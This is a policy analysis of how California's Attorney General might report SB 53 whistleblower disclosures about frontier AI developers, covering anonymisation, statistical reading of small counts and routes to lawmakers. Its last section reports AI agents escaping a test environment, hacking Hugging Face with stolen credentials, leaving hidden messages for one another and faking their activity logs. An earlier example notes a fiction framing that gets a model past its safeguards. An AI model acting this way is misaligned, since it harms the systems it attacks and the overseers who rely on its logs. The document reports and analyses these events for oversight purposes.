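Zeros in this table could reveal hidden information, even though CalHHS normally leaves zeros in place because nobody can be identified from something that didn't happen. If the office hid every other figure inside the table but left the zeros and the total of six, readers would see five hidden figures. Each must be at least one, and they add up to six, so four must be one and the fifth must be two. The zeros would also show that Developer C's only disclosures concerned an unreported incident.

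The office could publish the year's figures in three ways:

| | Strict minimum of 11 | Merged groups of at least 3 | Bands that can include zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Fewer than 11 | 6 | 6 |
| By developer | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Skipped tests | Not shown | 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Help with weapons | Not shown | In a combined group of 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Loss of control | Not shown | In the same group of 3 | 0 to 2 |
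| Unreported incident | Not shown | In the same group of 3 | 0 to 2 |

Under the strict minimum, the report would give only a vague total, so lawmakers would learn that at least one covered employee came forward but not whether anyone had warned about weapons. If the office used the points system instead, it could give the exact total of six.

The merged version shows that skipped tests accounted for half of the disclosures. Developer C would learn that three employees raised one of the other subjects, but not whether any of them mentioned an unreported incident. But the combined group makes little sense as a category, and the office might need a different grouping the next year.

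The banded version is the better of the two looser designs. It keeps all four subjects and shows which was most common, without revealing whether anyone raised the other three. Sixteen different sets of subject totals would fit the published figures, and in some of them nobody reported a hidden incident. The office could also use the same bands every year.

Neither looser design fully protects Developer A's employees. If only two people there had objected to skipped tests and both called the Attorney General, a figure of "3 to 5" would give the company good reason to suspect them. Staff should therefore use what the employees said about who else had complained to check how far each table would let a company narrow its suspects. If any company could narrow them to fewer than five people, the office should publish only the total that year.

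### Written descriptions

Prose can reveal more than a table. Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024), in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*, give the example of an employee who reports that her manager poured a toxin into a sink. A version that names the manager and the date points to about five colleagues in his group as the possible source. A version that omits his name but says it happened "after our group meeting" points to the same five, or to her alone if only she stayed behind. Removing all specific details protects her, but the reader then learns only that somebody poured a liquid into something.

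Tools that remove names and other identifiers don't solve this. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found that a commercial tool from Microsoft Azure failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical texts. Adding noise to the texts reduced the risk but made them much less useful.

Writing style can also reveal who a whistleblower is. Staufer and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a whistleblower's text in a neutral style. In a test on film reviews by 62 people, it cut the accuracy of software that identifies authors from about 99% to 31%. Random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time, so much of the risk remained.

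Newer language models are better at finding such clues. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models picked the correct author of a scientific text from a group of closely related experts 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent with full internet access could use pseudonymous profiles and conversations to identify users of the Hacker News forum and people Anthropic had interviewed. An employer would have better material to search, including years of each employee's messages.

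These experiments mostly used people's own words, whereas state staff will write the annual report. The Attorney General's office can remove most of the risk that writing style will identify an employee by never quoting or closely paraphrasing her. The content could still identify her, and she is often the best judge of that risk. Staufer and colleagues ask the whistleblower to help decide which details are dangerous, because she knows who else was in the room. The office could do the same when an anonymous whistleblower calls back with her case number.

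### Applying the other exclusions

Besides protecting the employee, the annual report must follow SB 53's other exclusions, which mostly cover information that "would" compromise an interest. That standard is harder to meet than "might". The example sentences below are invented, and any that pass these exclusions would still have to protect the employee.

#### Trade secrets

A trade secret is, broadly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

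- Passes: "Several disclosures alleged that developers had released models before finishing tests that their published frameworks required."
- Fails: "To save time before a release, one developer skipped tests of a new method that halves the cost of training."

The framework is already public, and competitors gain nothing from learning that a company ignored it. But a rival could copy the training method or try to work out how it was done, so the office could remove the method and keep the allegation.

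#### Cybersecurity

- Passes: "Some disclosures alleged that developers had not followed their own published security practices."
- Fails: "At one developer, staff can copy a model's weights from a shared server without a second login."

An attacker could use the second sentence immediately, even without the company's name, by trying the few likely targets. The case for excluding it would be weaker once the company fixed the fault, but the details could still identify the employee who reported it.

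#### Public safety

- Passes: "Some disclosures warned that a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon."
- Fails: "One model gives instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen when a user presents the request as fiction."

The first sentence repeats a type of danger that SB 53 lists. The second tells people how to get around the model's safeguards. This exclusion protects the public rather than the developer, so the developer's consent wouldn't be enough to allow publication.

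#### National security

- Passes: "The office referred some disclosures to federal authorities."
- Fails: "Federal agents suspect that a foreign intelligence service recruited an employee of one developer."

The second sentence could warn the foreign service that investigators had noticed. The office should also be careful with denials. If it wrote "no disclosure concerned foreign spying" in one year and omitted the sentence the next, readers would notice. It should either always omit such statements or use wording that never needs to change.

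#### Other laws

- Passes: "The office is still reviewing some of the calls it received on its hotline."
- Fails: "The office is conducting its initial review of a hotline call from an employee of Northgate AI."

The second sentence names the employer, an invented company, but the law governing the hotline requires the office to keep the employer's name confidential. Court orders sealing evidence or federal rules on classified information could also keep a sentence out of the report. These limits depend on the source of the information, so staff need to record where each fact came from.

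### The reason for secrecy and the risk of protecting companies

California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any law that limits public access to government documents. In section 6 of SB 53, the Legislature justified the act's exemptions from the Public Records Act by saying that the documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". It didn't mention companies' reputations, or even employees' fear of retaliation.

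That reason supports keeping the original documents secret, since a file may contain details of a weapon or an unfixed security hole. It is a weaker reason for withholding an anonymized sentence, because staff can remove the dangerous detail. The annual report's test is also narrower, because it covers information that "would" cause harm rather than any document that "may" contain something that "could".

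Even so, the exclusions could protect a developer from embarrassment. A company could argue that any account of a safety failure helps attackers, or that its testing practices are trade secrets. The Attorney General doesn't have to explain omissions, so an office that wants to avoid a dispute with a powerful company, or to hide its own slow response, might accept a weak argument.

The office has good grounds in the text to refuse. Embarrassment isn't on the list of exclusions, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't show that anyone has learned a trade secret. For each proposed omission, staff should identify who could misuse the information and how. If they can name only critics, customers or investors who would think less of the company, the information should stay in. If the office kept an internal written record of these decisions, a later Attorney General could check whether it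 had used the exclusions fairly.

Protecting the employee creates a harder problem, because it can hide a company's conduct even when the office acts in good faith. The range "0 to 2" hides Developer C's incident because the company could otherwise identify the employee who reported it. A broader reading of the law wouldn't help, since the fact that would inform the public could also expose the employee. The office should protect the employee in the annual report and use its enforcement powers to pursue the incident.

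## Telling whether the numbers show noncompliance

Once the Attorney General's office has removed everything that could identify an employee, a legislator, journalist or analyst may have little more than a total to work with. That total depends on how many dangers and violations arose at frontier developers, how many of them covered employees noticed, and how often those employees were willing to tell the Attorney General. Very different years can therefore produce the same figure, as in this invented example:

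| | Problems in the year | Share that covered employees notice | Share of noticed problems they disclose | Expected disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful companies, confident staff | 10 | 80% | 50% | 4 |
| Careless companies, frightened staff | 100 | 80% | 5% | 4 |
| Careless companies, problems that are hard to see | 100 | 8% | 50% | 4 |

The annual report will contain only the last column. If that number rises from four to eight, violations may have doubled, or staff may trust the hotline more while the number of violations has stayed the same.

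### How far a count can fall below the truth

Research on other workplaces suggests that most violations are never reported to the government. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed shop and restaurant workers and found that 38% had experienced violations of labor standards. Of those workers, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% reported to a state or federal agency. At those rates, about 380 of every 1,000 workers would have a violation to report, and about five would contact the government.

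The researchers link this gap to fear of retaliation. They also found that unionized workers complained to the government at eight times the rate of other workers. AI researchers work in very different conditions, so 1.4% isn't an estimate for California. But the study shows how much the number of complaints can depend on whether workers feel safe complaining.

*Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, an older study of federal wage and safety laws, similarly found that complaint rates varied widely between industries and that compliance explained only a small part of the complaints.

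Employees also can't disclose what they don't notice. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, whoever finds them. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients came under extra scrutiny that made existing frauds more likely to surface.

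Some violations are easier for insiders to see than others. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi, who work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, studied about 3,149 SEC enforcement actions from 2011 to 2025. Cases involving poor record-keeping accounted for roughly 60% of the $55.8 billion in penalties, and insider trading for about 1.2%. They argue that the dominant categories leave paper trails inside companies, whereas market manipulation is largely invisible from inside any one firm. Their evidence is indirect because the SEC doesn't disclose which cases began with a whistleblower. Some violations may also account for more of the penalties because they are more common or a higher priority for the agency.

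If the same holds at AI companies, the annual report will overrepresent violations that show up in documents. Many employees could notice that a test result is missing from a file, but far fewer, and perhaps none, would recognize that a model had deceived its developer's monitoring system. If every disclosure in a year concerned paperwork, that wouldn't show that the models were safe.

### What chance alone can produce

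Statisticians often describe the chance variation in yearly totals with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k events in a year is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With an average of four disclosures a year, the formula gives these results:

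| Disclosures in the year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% |
| 1 or 2 | 22.0% |
| 3 to 5 | 54.7% |
| 6 or 7 | 16.4% |
| 8 or more | 5.1% |

If the average is four disclosures a year, eight or more would occur in about one year in 20 with no change at the companies. But nobody will know the average when the first annual report appears.

#### A rise from four to eight

Suppose the first annual report lists four disclosures and the second lists eight. If the underlying rate was the same in both years, each of the 12 disclosures was equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. The chance that eight or more would fall in the second year is then about 0.19, so the increase from four to eight is weak evidence that the rate rose.

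To pass the conventional 5% test, the second total would have to reach 12. If the true average doubled from four to eight, the count would reach 12 in only about one year in nine. An analyst who finds "no significant increase" after two or three editions therefore learns little, because a serious deterioration could easily produce the same result.

Larger numbers make the same proportional change much more convincing. If the underlying rate were steady, the chance of a rise from 40 to 80 would be below one in 1,000. California probably won't have totals like that for years, if ever.

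#### A count of zero

If disclosures average three a year, about 5% of years will have none (e^(−3)), so a count of zero is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with an average of up to about three a year. If employees disclose one concern in 20, an average of three disclosures means about 60 concerns a year. If they disclose 1.4%, the rate at which the retail and restaurant workers went to an agency, it means more than 200.

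These are upper limits, and a year with no problems would also produce zero disclosures. But a zero would rule out some of the earlier estimates, which ranged from 0.1 to 60 disclosures a year. If the true average were 12 or more, the chance of a year with none would be less than one in 100,000. So if the office had reviewed everything it received, a reader could discard the most optimistic assumptions about how many employees are covered and how readily they come forward.

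#### When disclosures aren't independent

The Poisson model fails if one event prompts several disclosures. Suppose an average year has two events and two employees disclose each one. The average is still four disclosures, but the chance of eight or more rises from about 5% to about 14%, because it now takes only four events. Counting events instead of disclosures largely solves this problem.

#### How the arithmetic fares at nuclear plants

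From 2020 to 2024, the NRC received at most five allegations a year from workers at each of the fuel facilities it lists, and it concluded that none of the facilities had enough to reveal a trend. California's total for the entire frontier AI industry may be no larger, in which case it might not reveal a trend either.

The jumps at Quad Cities and Saint Lucie in 2024 were bigger. If the rate of allegations were steady, a rise like Quad Cities' from three to 11 would have a probability of about 3%. One such jump would be unsurprising among the more than 50 sites on the list, and inspectors found no problem at Quad Cities. A rise like Saint Lucie's from four to 20 would have a probability of about one in 1,300, so chance is a poor explanation even among 50 sites, and inspectors did find a problem there. These findings are what the arithmetic would predict, but two cases are too few to validate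 the method.

Operators had been reluctant to take concerns to their superiors, so the jump probably reflected, at least in part, a change in where people reported them. California's total could rise for the same reason.

Allegations then fell at both sites, from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025 at Saint Lucie and from 11 to three at Quad Cities, according to NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which includes allegations from people outside the plants. The drop at Saint Lucie followed inspections and corrective work, while the drop at Quad Cities could be a return to normal after an unusual year. Someone looking only at the counts would struggle to distinguish the two.

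### What larger volumes have meant elsewhere

More whistleblowing reports inside a company may not mean more wrongdoing there. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems. Firms with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer and cheaper material lawsuits. If reports mainly reflected misconduct, those firms would be expected to face more fines and lawsuits.

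*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. It compares firms one standard deviation apart in their use of internal whistleblowing systems, roughly the gap between an average user and a fairly heavy one. In the following year, the heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

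Stubben and Welch's explanation is that reports let managers fix problems before they become expensive. Alternatively, well-run firms may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The earlier version found that companies with weaker governance or more signs of manipulated earnings used their reporting systems less. Under either explanation, a low number of internal reports was not reassuring.

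The finding applies only partly to the annual report. More than half of the internal reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, while 8.1% concerned workplace safety and 0.7% accounting. The reports also went to managers, who could act on them, whereas many employees go to the state because managers did nothing. A rise in disclosures to the Attorney General could therefore be a sign that companies' internal channels are working badly, even if a rise in the use of those channels would be a good sign.

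Incentives can also increase the number of reports. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue firms that defraud the federal government and keep part of the money. It compares regions where appeals court decisions increased whistleblowers' potential rewards with other regions. Lawsuits rose by 6.9% where rewards grew. The government then spent longer investigating, and joined or settled a slightly larger share of cases, so the additional lawsuits weren't mostly meritless.

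SB 53 offers no reward, but other changes could have a similar effect. If a successful retaliation lawsuit made employees more confident in the law, disclosures could increase with no change in companies' behavior, and the additional ones could be as sound as the earlier ones.

A fall in disclosures can also be good news. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) found significantly less misreporting at firms that employees had accused than at similar firms, an effect that lasted at least two years. If several disclosures in 2026 led companies to follow their frameworks more carefully, a lower total in 2027 could mean that the law was working, though it could also mean that the companies had frightened their staff out of reporting.

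### Whether tips predict enforcement

Several studies have found that whistleblowers' information is valuable to regulators. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that cases involving whistleblowers began sooner and ended with higher penalties and longer prison sentences. According to CFO, a publication for finance executives, the data covered 658 federal investigations, 22.5% of which involved whistleblowers, and companies in those cases were 8.5% more likely to face monetary sanctions.

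But the study included only allegations that had a matching enforcement action, so it can't show what share of all tips lead to enforcement. A reader of the annual report would need that share to estimate how many violations to expect from five disclosures.

Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle-Blowing*, started instead from 218 cases between 1989 and 2004 in which employees accused their firms of financial misconduct. They compared each firm with a similar one that nobody had accused. Some allegations had appeared in the press, and others came from complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles claims of retaliation. Accused firms in both the press and OSHA groups went on to perform relatively poorly, but the authors report more corrections to earnings and more shareholder lawsuits only for the press group.

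One likely reason is that a journalist had already judged the allegation worth publishing. If so, allegations that someone has checked are better warnings than unchecked ones, and so would be disclosures that the Attorney General's staff have properly assessed.

Outsiders can't calculate a success rate for SEC tips either. The agency used to publish the number of open investigations linked to tips, but its report for fiscal 2022 dropped this figure and five others without explanation (Platt 2023, *Going Dark(er)*). The others included the share of company insiders receiving awards who had first raised their concerns internally, and the share of awards for tips that opened a new investigation instead of assisting an existing one. Platt argued that none of these figures could identify a whistleblower in a program that received 12,300 tips that year. California has a much better reason to withhold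 such details, but readers should still compare each edition's headings with the previous edition's, because a missing row is easy to overlook.

### Details that would make a pattern visible

A total can't show a pattern of noncompliance on its own. Four additional details would help, where the office can publish them safely.

#### Independent disclosures about one event

Disclosures from two employees who separately witnessed the same violation are much stronger evidence than a disclosure from one. Suppose a single allegation has a 22% chance of being right, about the rate at which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission substantiates concerns about reactors, and a second employee would make the same disclosure 10% of the time if the allegation is true and 1% of the time if it is mistaken. After the second disclosure, the chance that the allegation is right rises to about 74%. If the second employee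 is only repeating what the first one said, the chance stays at 22%.

The last two percentages are invented, but the contrast shows why a reader needs to know whether the callers had separate sources. Readers can't tell this from the number of disclosures per event. The office would have to ask each employee how they learned of the problem, as NAVEX's system does, and report how many events had more than one independent source.

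Readers also need to know how many people made the disclosures, because a few people who file many can hide a change in everyone else's. According to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and 27,000 in 2025, an increase of about 8%. But two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before, according to the SEC. Excluding their tips, the total rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

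#### Repeated citations of one provision

When there are few disclosures, most of them will often cite the same duty by chance, though lawmakers may see this as a sign of a weak point in the law. Suppose six independent disclosures are each equally likely to concern public documents, compliance with a framework, or reports to OES. At least four will fall into the same category about 30% of the time, and at least five about 5% of the time.

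Disclosures about frameworks should outnumber those about the duty to report critical safety incidents, because a framework can contain dozens of promises and covered employees work with it every day, while critical safety incidents are rare. A majority of disclosures about frameworks in one edition would therefore be unremarkable. It would mean more if the same specific failure, such as releasing a model before finishing the promised tests, came up in separate events over several years. Two or three disclosures about concealed incidents would be more surprising than the same number about frameworks, because very few employees would be in a position to know about them.

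#### Substantiation

A substantiation rate based on a few cases is very imprecise. If reviewers substantiate three of four disclosures, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The number of substantiated violations is much more useful, because each one is a violation whatever the rate.

Counts of substantiated allegations that required the regulator to act can also be steadier than counts of all allegations. Watts Bar, a nuclear plant in Tennessee, drew 7, 12, 5 and 3 allegations in 2022 through 2025. NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists 1, 3, 1 and 1 for the same years. From 2023 to 2025, total allegations fell by nine, while those requiring the regulator to act fell by only two.

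Readers should check what the office substantiated, since it may have confirmed a danger that is alarming but lawful. They should also check why other cases failed. Of the 2024 reactor discrimination concerns that met the NRC's initial test and that the agency had closed by April 2025, 83% ended because the employee chose to withdraw. Those cases provide almost no evidence about whether the employer had discriminated.

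Regulators sometimes fail to act on accurate warnings. Call and colleagues cite the whistleblower who tried for nine years to alert the SEC to Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. An annual report covering those years would have listed his warnings as unsubstantiated.

#### Concerns the company had already heard

The fourth detail is how many employees had first told their company, and what the company did. Dey and colleagues read whistleblowers' accounts in their lawsuits. Most said the firm ignored the problem, and 10% said the firm tried to cover it up. Firms opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. They fired the employee in more than a third, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. These are one side's allegations in a legal dispute, but they show what a breakdown of companies' responses could look like.

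Among employees who report to the Attorney General, the share who went to their company first will probably be high in any year. Employees whose managers fixed the problem have no reason to report it to the state, so the Attorney General mostly hears about failures. A figure of 80% therefore wouldn't show that internal channels usually fail. To judge that, a reader would need the total number of concerns employees raised internally, which SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish.

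The report would be most informative if it included both this detail and whether the state substantiated the violation. If the state substantiated a violation that managers had known about for months, the company couldn't plausibly call it an oversight. Several such cases would suggest that SB 53's internal channels weren't enough to make companies comply.

### One substantiated disclosure or ten unexamined ones

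An annual report with one disclosure that reviewers substantiated as a violation establishes that a developer broke the law, while a report with ten disclosures that nobody has assessed does not, even though it will probably get bigger headlines.

The ten may still include real violations. If each had a 22% chance of being right, independently of the others, about two would be right on average, and the chance that all ten were wrong would be about 8%. At 47%, the rate at which the NRC substantiates concerns about other uses of radioactive material, that chance would be less than one in 500. But if all ten callers were repeating the same rumor, there would be only one allegation to test, and at the 22% rate it would have a 78% chance of being wrong. No published total can show whether the callers were separate witnesses or were repeating one rumor.

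The seriousness of the disclosures matters too. The substantiated disclosure might concern a clerical lapse in a transparency report, while the other ten might warn that a model helps people make a pathogen. A legislator should then worry more about the ten and press for a quick review, but the numbers wouldn't yet be enough to conclude that companies had broken the law.

### A checklist for the first annual report

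The first edition could take many forms, but three seem especially likely to be misread.

#### Zero disclosures

- Check whether the zero refers to disclosures received or disclosures reviewed. The department sought money for this work only from July 2026, so a backlog could explain it.
- Look for the number of people who contacted the office but weren't covered employees. If ten contractors called, the definition may be the problem.
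- Read zero as "an average of up to about three a year". It supports neither "AI companies are following the law" nor "employees are too scared to speak".
- Compare it with the OES report, with care. If companies reported incidents and no employee made a disclosure, staff may have seen no need to repeat what the state already knew.
- Wait for more editions. Three consecutive years of zero would lower the upper limit from about three disclosures a year to about one.

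#### A handful with no detail

Suppose that the report gives a total of five and nothing else.

- Find the counting rules. Without a definition of "covered employee" and "reviewed", five could mean five phone calls or five completed assessments.
- Ask how many people and how many events lie behind the total.
- Don't call the five disclosures violations. All of them could concern lawful dangers, and some could be mistaken.
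- Treat the number as imprecise. Five disclosures are compatible with an average of anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 a year.
- Be slow to announce a trend next year. If the total then rose from five, it would have to reach 13 to pass the 5% test, and only if the counting rules hadn't changed.
- See whether the office explains the missing detail. If it cites employees' confidentiality, the explanation is plausible for a total this small. If it cites trade secrets, ask how a breakdown into three broad categories could reveal one.

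#### A handful with substantiated framework violations

Suppose that the report lists five disclosures and that reviewers substantiated three as breaches of a published framework.

- Check whether the three concern separate events. Three employees who describe one skipped test have exposed one violation.
- Look for any statement that the breaches came from more than one developer. If California has six frontier developers at most, breaches at three would involve at least half of the industry, which is a much stronger finding than the small count suggests.
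- Read what the companies failed to do. Skipping a test for help with biological weapons is far more serious than updating a document late.
- See whether managers knew before the employee went to the state, and whether the company has since corrected the problem.
- Count the open reviews. If the other two disclosures are still under review, the final number of violations could be as high as five.
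- Don't turn three out of five into a rate. It doesn't mean that companies break 60% of their promises, or that 60% of future disclosures will prove correct.
- State the finding as a minimum: frontier developers broke their frameworks at least as many times as there are separate substantiated events. Employees may not have noticed or disclosed other breaches.

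## Getting findings to lawmakers and what moves them

California Government Code section 9795 governs how state agencies deliver the reports the Legislature requires. Under it, the Attorney General sends the annual report to the Secretary of the Senate, the Chief Clerk of the Assembly and the Legislative Counsel, who heads the Legislature's legal office. The Attorney General's staff must also send every member a summary of no more than one page, but members get the full text only if they ask for it. Each house notes the report's arrival in its journal, and the Legislative Counsel keeps a public list of what agencies have filed.

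Most of the 120 legislators will therefore see one page at most, so any warning about how to read the numbers needs to be on it. An invented summary for a year with six disclosures might read:

> The office reviewed six disclosures from covered employees. Three alleged that developers had skipped tests their published frameworks require, and the office has not yet confirmed these allegations. The total does not show how often developers break the law, because employees may not notice or disclose a violation. We have withheld some details to protect the employees.

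The Attorney General doesn't have to post the report online, but the journals and the list will show that it exists, and anyone can then request a copy. Nobody who receives the report has to respond to it or hold a hearing.

### Who will be in office

The report is due on January 1, 2027, three days before Gavin Newsom's term as governor ends. *It’s official* (Kuang, 2026) reported that voters had chosen Xavier Becerra to replace him, so a report that came a week late would go to Becerra.

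Attorney General Rob Bonta won another term in November, according to Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). If he serves all of it, he could oversee the report's first five editions, so his choice of categories and counting rules may last.

SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, is leaving the state Senate to take the congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi vacates in January (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*), so another legislator will have to sponsor any change to the bill's whistleblower provisions. Two possible sponsors are Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee in 2026, and state Senator Jerry McNerney, since each wrote an AI oversight bill that became law in September 2026.

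Lawmakers would usually have only about seven weeks after the report is due to introduce a bill based on it, because the Legislature's deadline for new bills tends to fall in the second half of February. If the Attorney General files the report in March, they may have to amend an existing bill or wait until 2028.

### Sending lawmakers the full disclosure

SB 53 also provides a faster and more detailed route. Section 22757.13(e), as enacted, lets the Attorney General or OES send covered employees' disclosures to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. A full disclosure can name the company, the model and the failure, and the office can send it at any time of year. But neither office has to use this power, and SB 53 sets no deadline for doing so. It also doesn't require the annual report to state how often disclosures have been sent this way.

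The office must weigh security and trade-secret risks before sending a disclosure to lawmakers, but it can still send it even if those risks are real. The hotline's confidentiality rule is stricter because it protects the caller's identity and the employer's name during the initial review. The office would probably have to finish that review or remove the employer's name first.

#### What the public-records exemption covers

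Section 22757.13(f) exempts disclosures from the Public Records Act, so a journalist who requests one from the Attorney General can expect a refusal. An exemption like this generally lets an agency withhold a document but doesn't forbid anyone to reveal it, so it doesn't stop a legislator from quoting a disclosure. Any limit on quoting would have to come from conditions the Attorney General attached when sending it.

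The exemption also doesn't fit the Legislature well, because the Public Records Act doesn't apply there. Lawmakers' files fall under the Legislative Open Records Act, which protects some records, including members' correspondence. SB 53 doesn't add employees' disclosures to those protected records. A committee should settle which protection applies before it accepts a disclosure.

A company might also obtain a whistleblower disclosure through a lawsuit. If the Attorney General sues a developer, the developer can demand relevant documents, and an exemption from public-records requests doesn't determine which ones it gets. The state could invoke the Evidence Code's privileges for official information and the identity of informers, but a judge might have to rule on the claim.

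#### What a legislator could do with it

Suppose the office sends a committee chair the invented disclosure from the researcher whose company skipped a biological-risk test before releasing a model. The chair can't hold a private hearing on it, because California's constitution requires legislative committees to meet in public, with a few exceptions. Those exceptions, such as personnel matters, Capitol security and lawyers' advice about litigation, don't include evidence about an AI company.

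At a public hearing, the chair could ask every developer whether it completed every test its framework requires before releasing its latest model. Asking them all protects the researcher, because asking her company about that one test would alert managers that someone had talked. If a company answered falsely, the chair would at least know it, and the company would have made a public statement that the Attorney General could investigate.

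Documents are more useful than answers because legislators can quote them. A committee authorized by its house can issue a subpoena, and anything obtained that way would be evidence independent of the researcher. The document request should cover several developers and several months of tests, for the same reason the question should.

The chair could also draft a bill without mentioning the disclosure, for example one that required developers to send their test results to OES. This would be the hardest course politically, because a bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and most members wouldn't have seen the evidence. Committee staff would have to justify the bill in a public analysis, and opponents could call the problem hypothetical. The Attorney General could help by approving a sentence for publication, such as "The office has received credible evidence that a developer released a model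 before finishing required tests." Publishing it would be safe only if the company couldn't work out who had come forward.

### What moved California's officials in 2026

California's AI policy changed quickly in the second half of 2026, before either agency had published a report under SB 53. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the agents escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. They seem to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026),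 citing the state's complaint, reported that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

SB 53 contained no such requirement. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to his agency, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His position is defensible, since the hack caused no known deaths or injuries, but a lawyer could dispute it under the category for deceptive models. The agents had left hidden messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception only during an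 evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and this evaluation measured hacking ability. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

On Friday, August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend the law, in a request quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The Next Web described a cynical interpretation, that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models' capabilities while taking credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, still welcomed the specific proposal because policymakers are often surprised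 that a model can be dangerous before its release.

The request came with ten days left in the legislative session, too late for a complicated amendment. OpenAI also backed four bills already before the Legislature, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. In September, Newsom signed McNerney's SB 813, which creates a framework for certifying independent organizations to assess AI models, and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which sets standards for AI auditors. Both bills dated from 2025, so the hack can't have inspired them, though it may have made them easier to pass and sign.

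Newsom's next step, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, was more clearly a response to events. It refers to AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols and to apparent attempts by people to use AI to make bioweapons. Newsom convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and told agencies to speed up work on the two new acts. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

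#### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. His staff served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

He did so mainly with older and broader laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition law and its public-nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. The unfair-competition law applies to unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry and doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other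 incidents* that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the unfair-competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

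No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI says that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

#### The governor's recommendations

Two days after the lawsuit, Newsom released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and OES. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. The main proposals include having the state set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing and expand incident reporting. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

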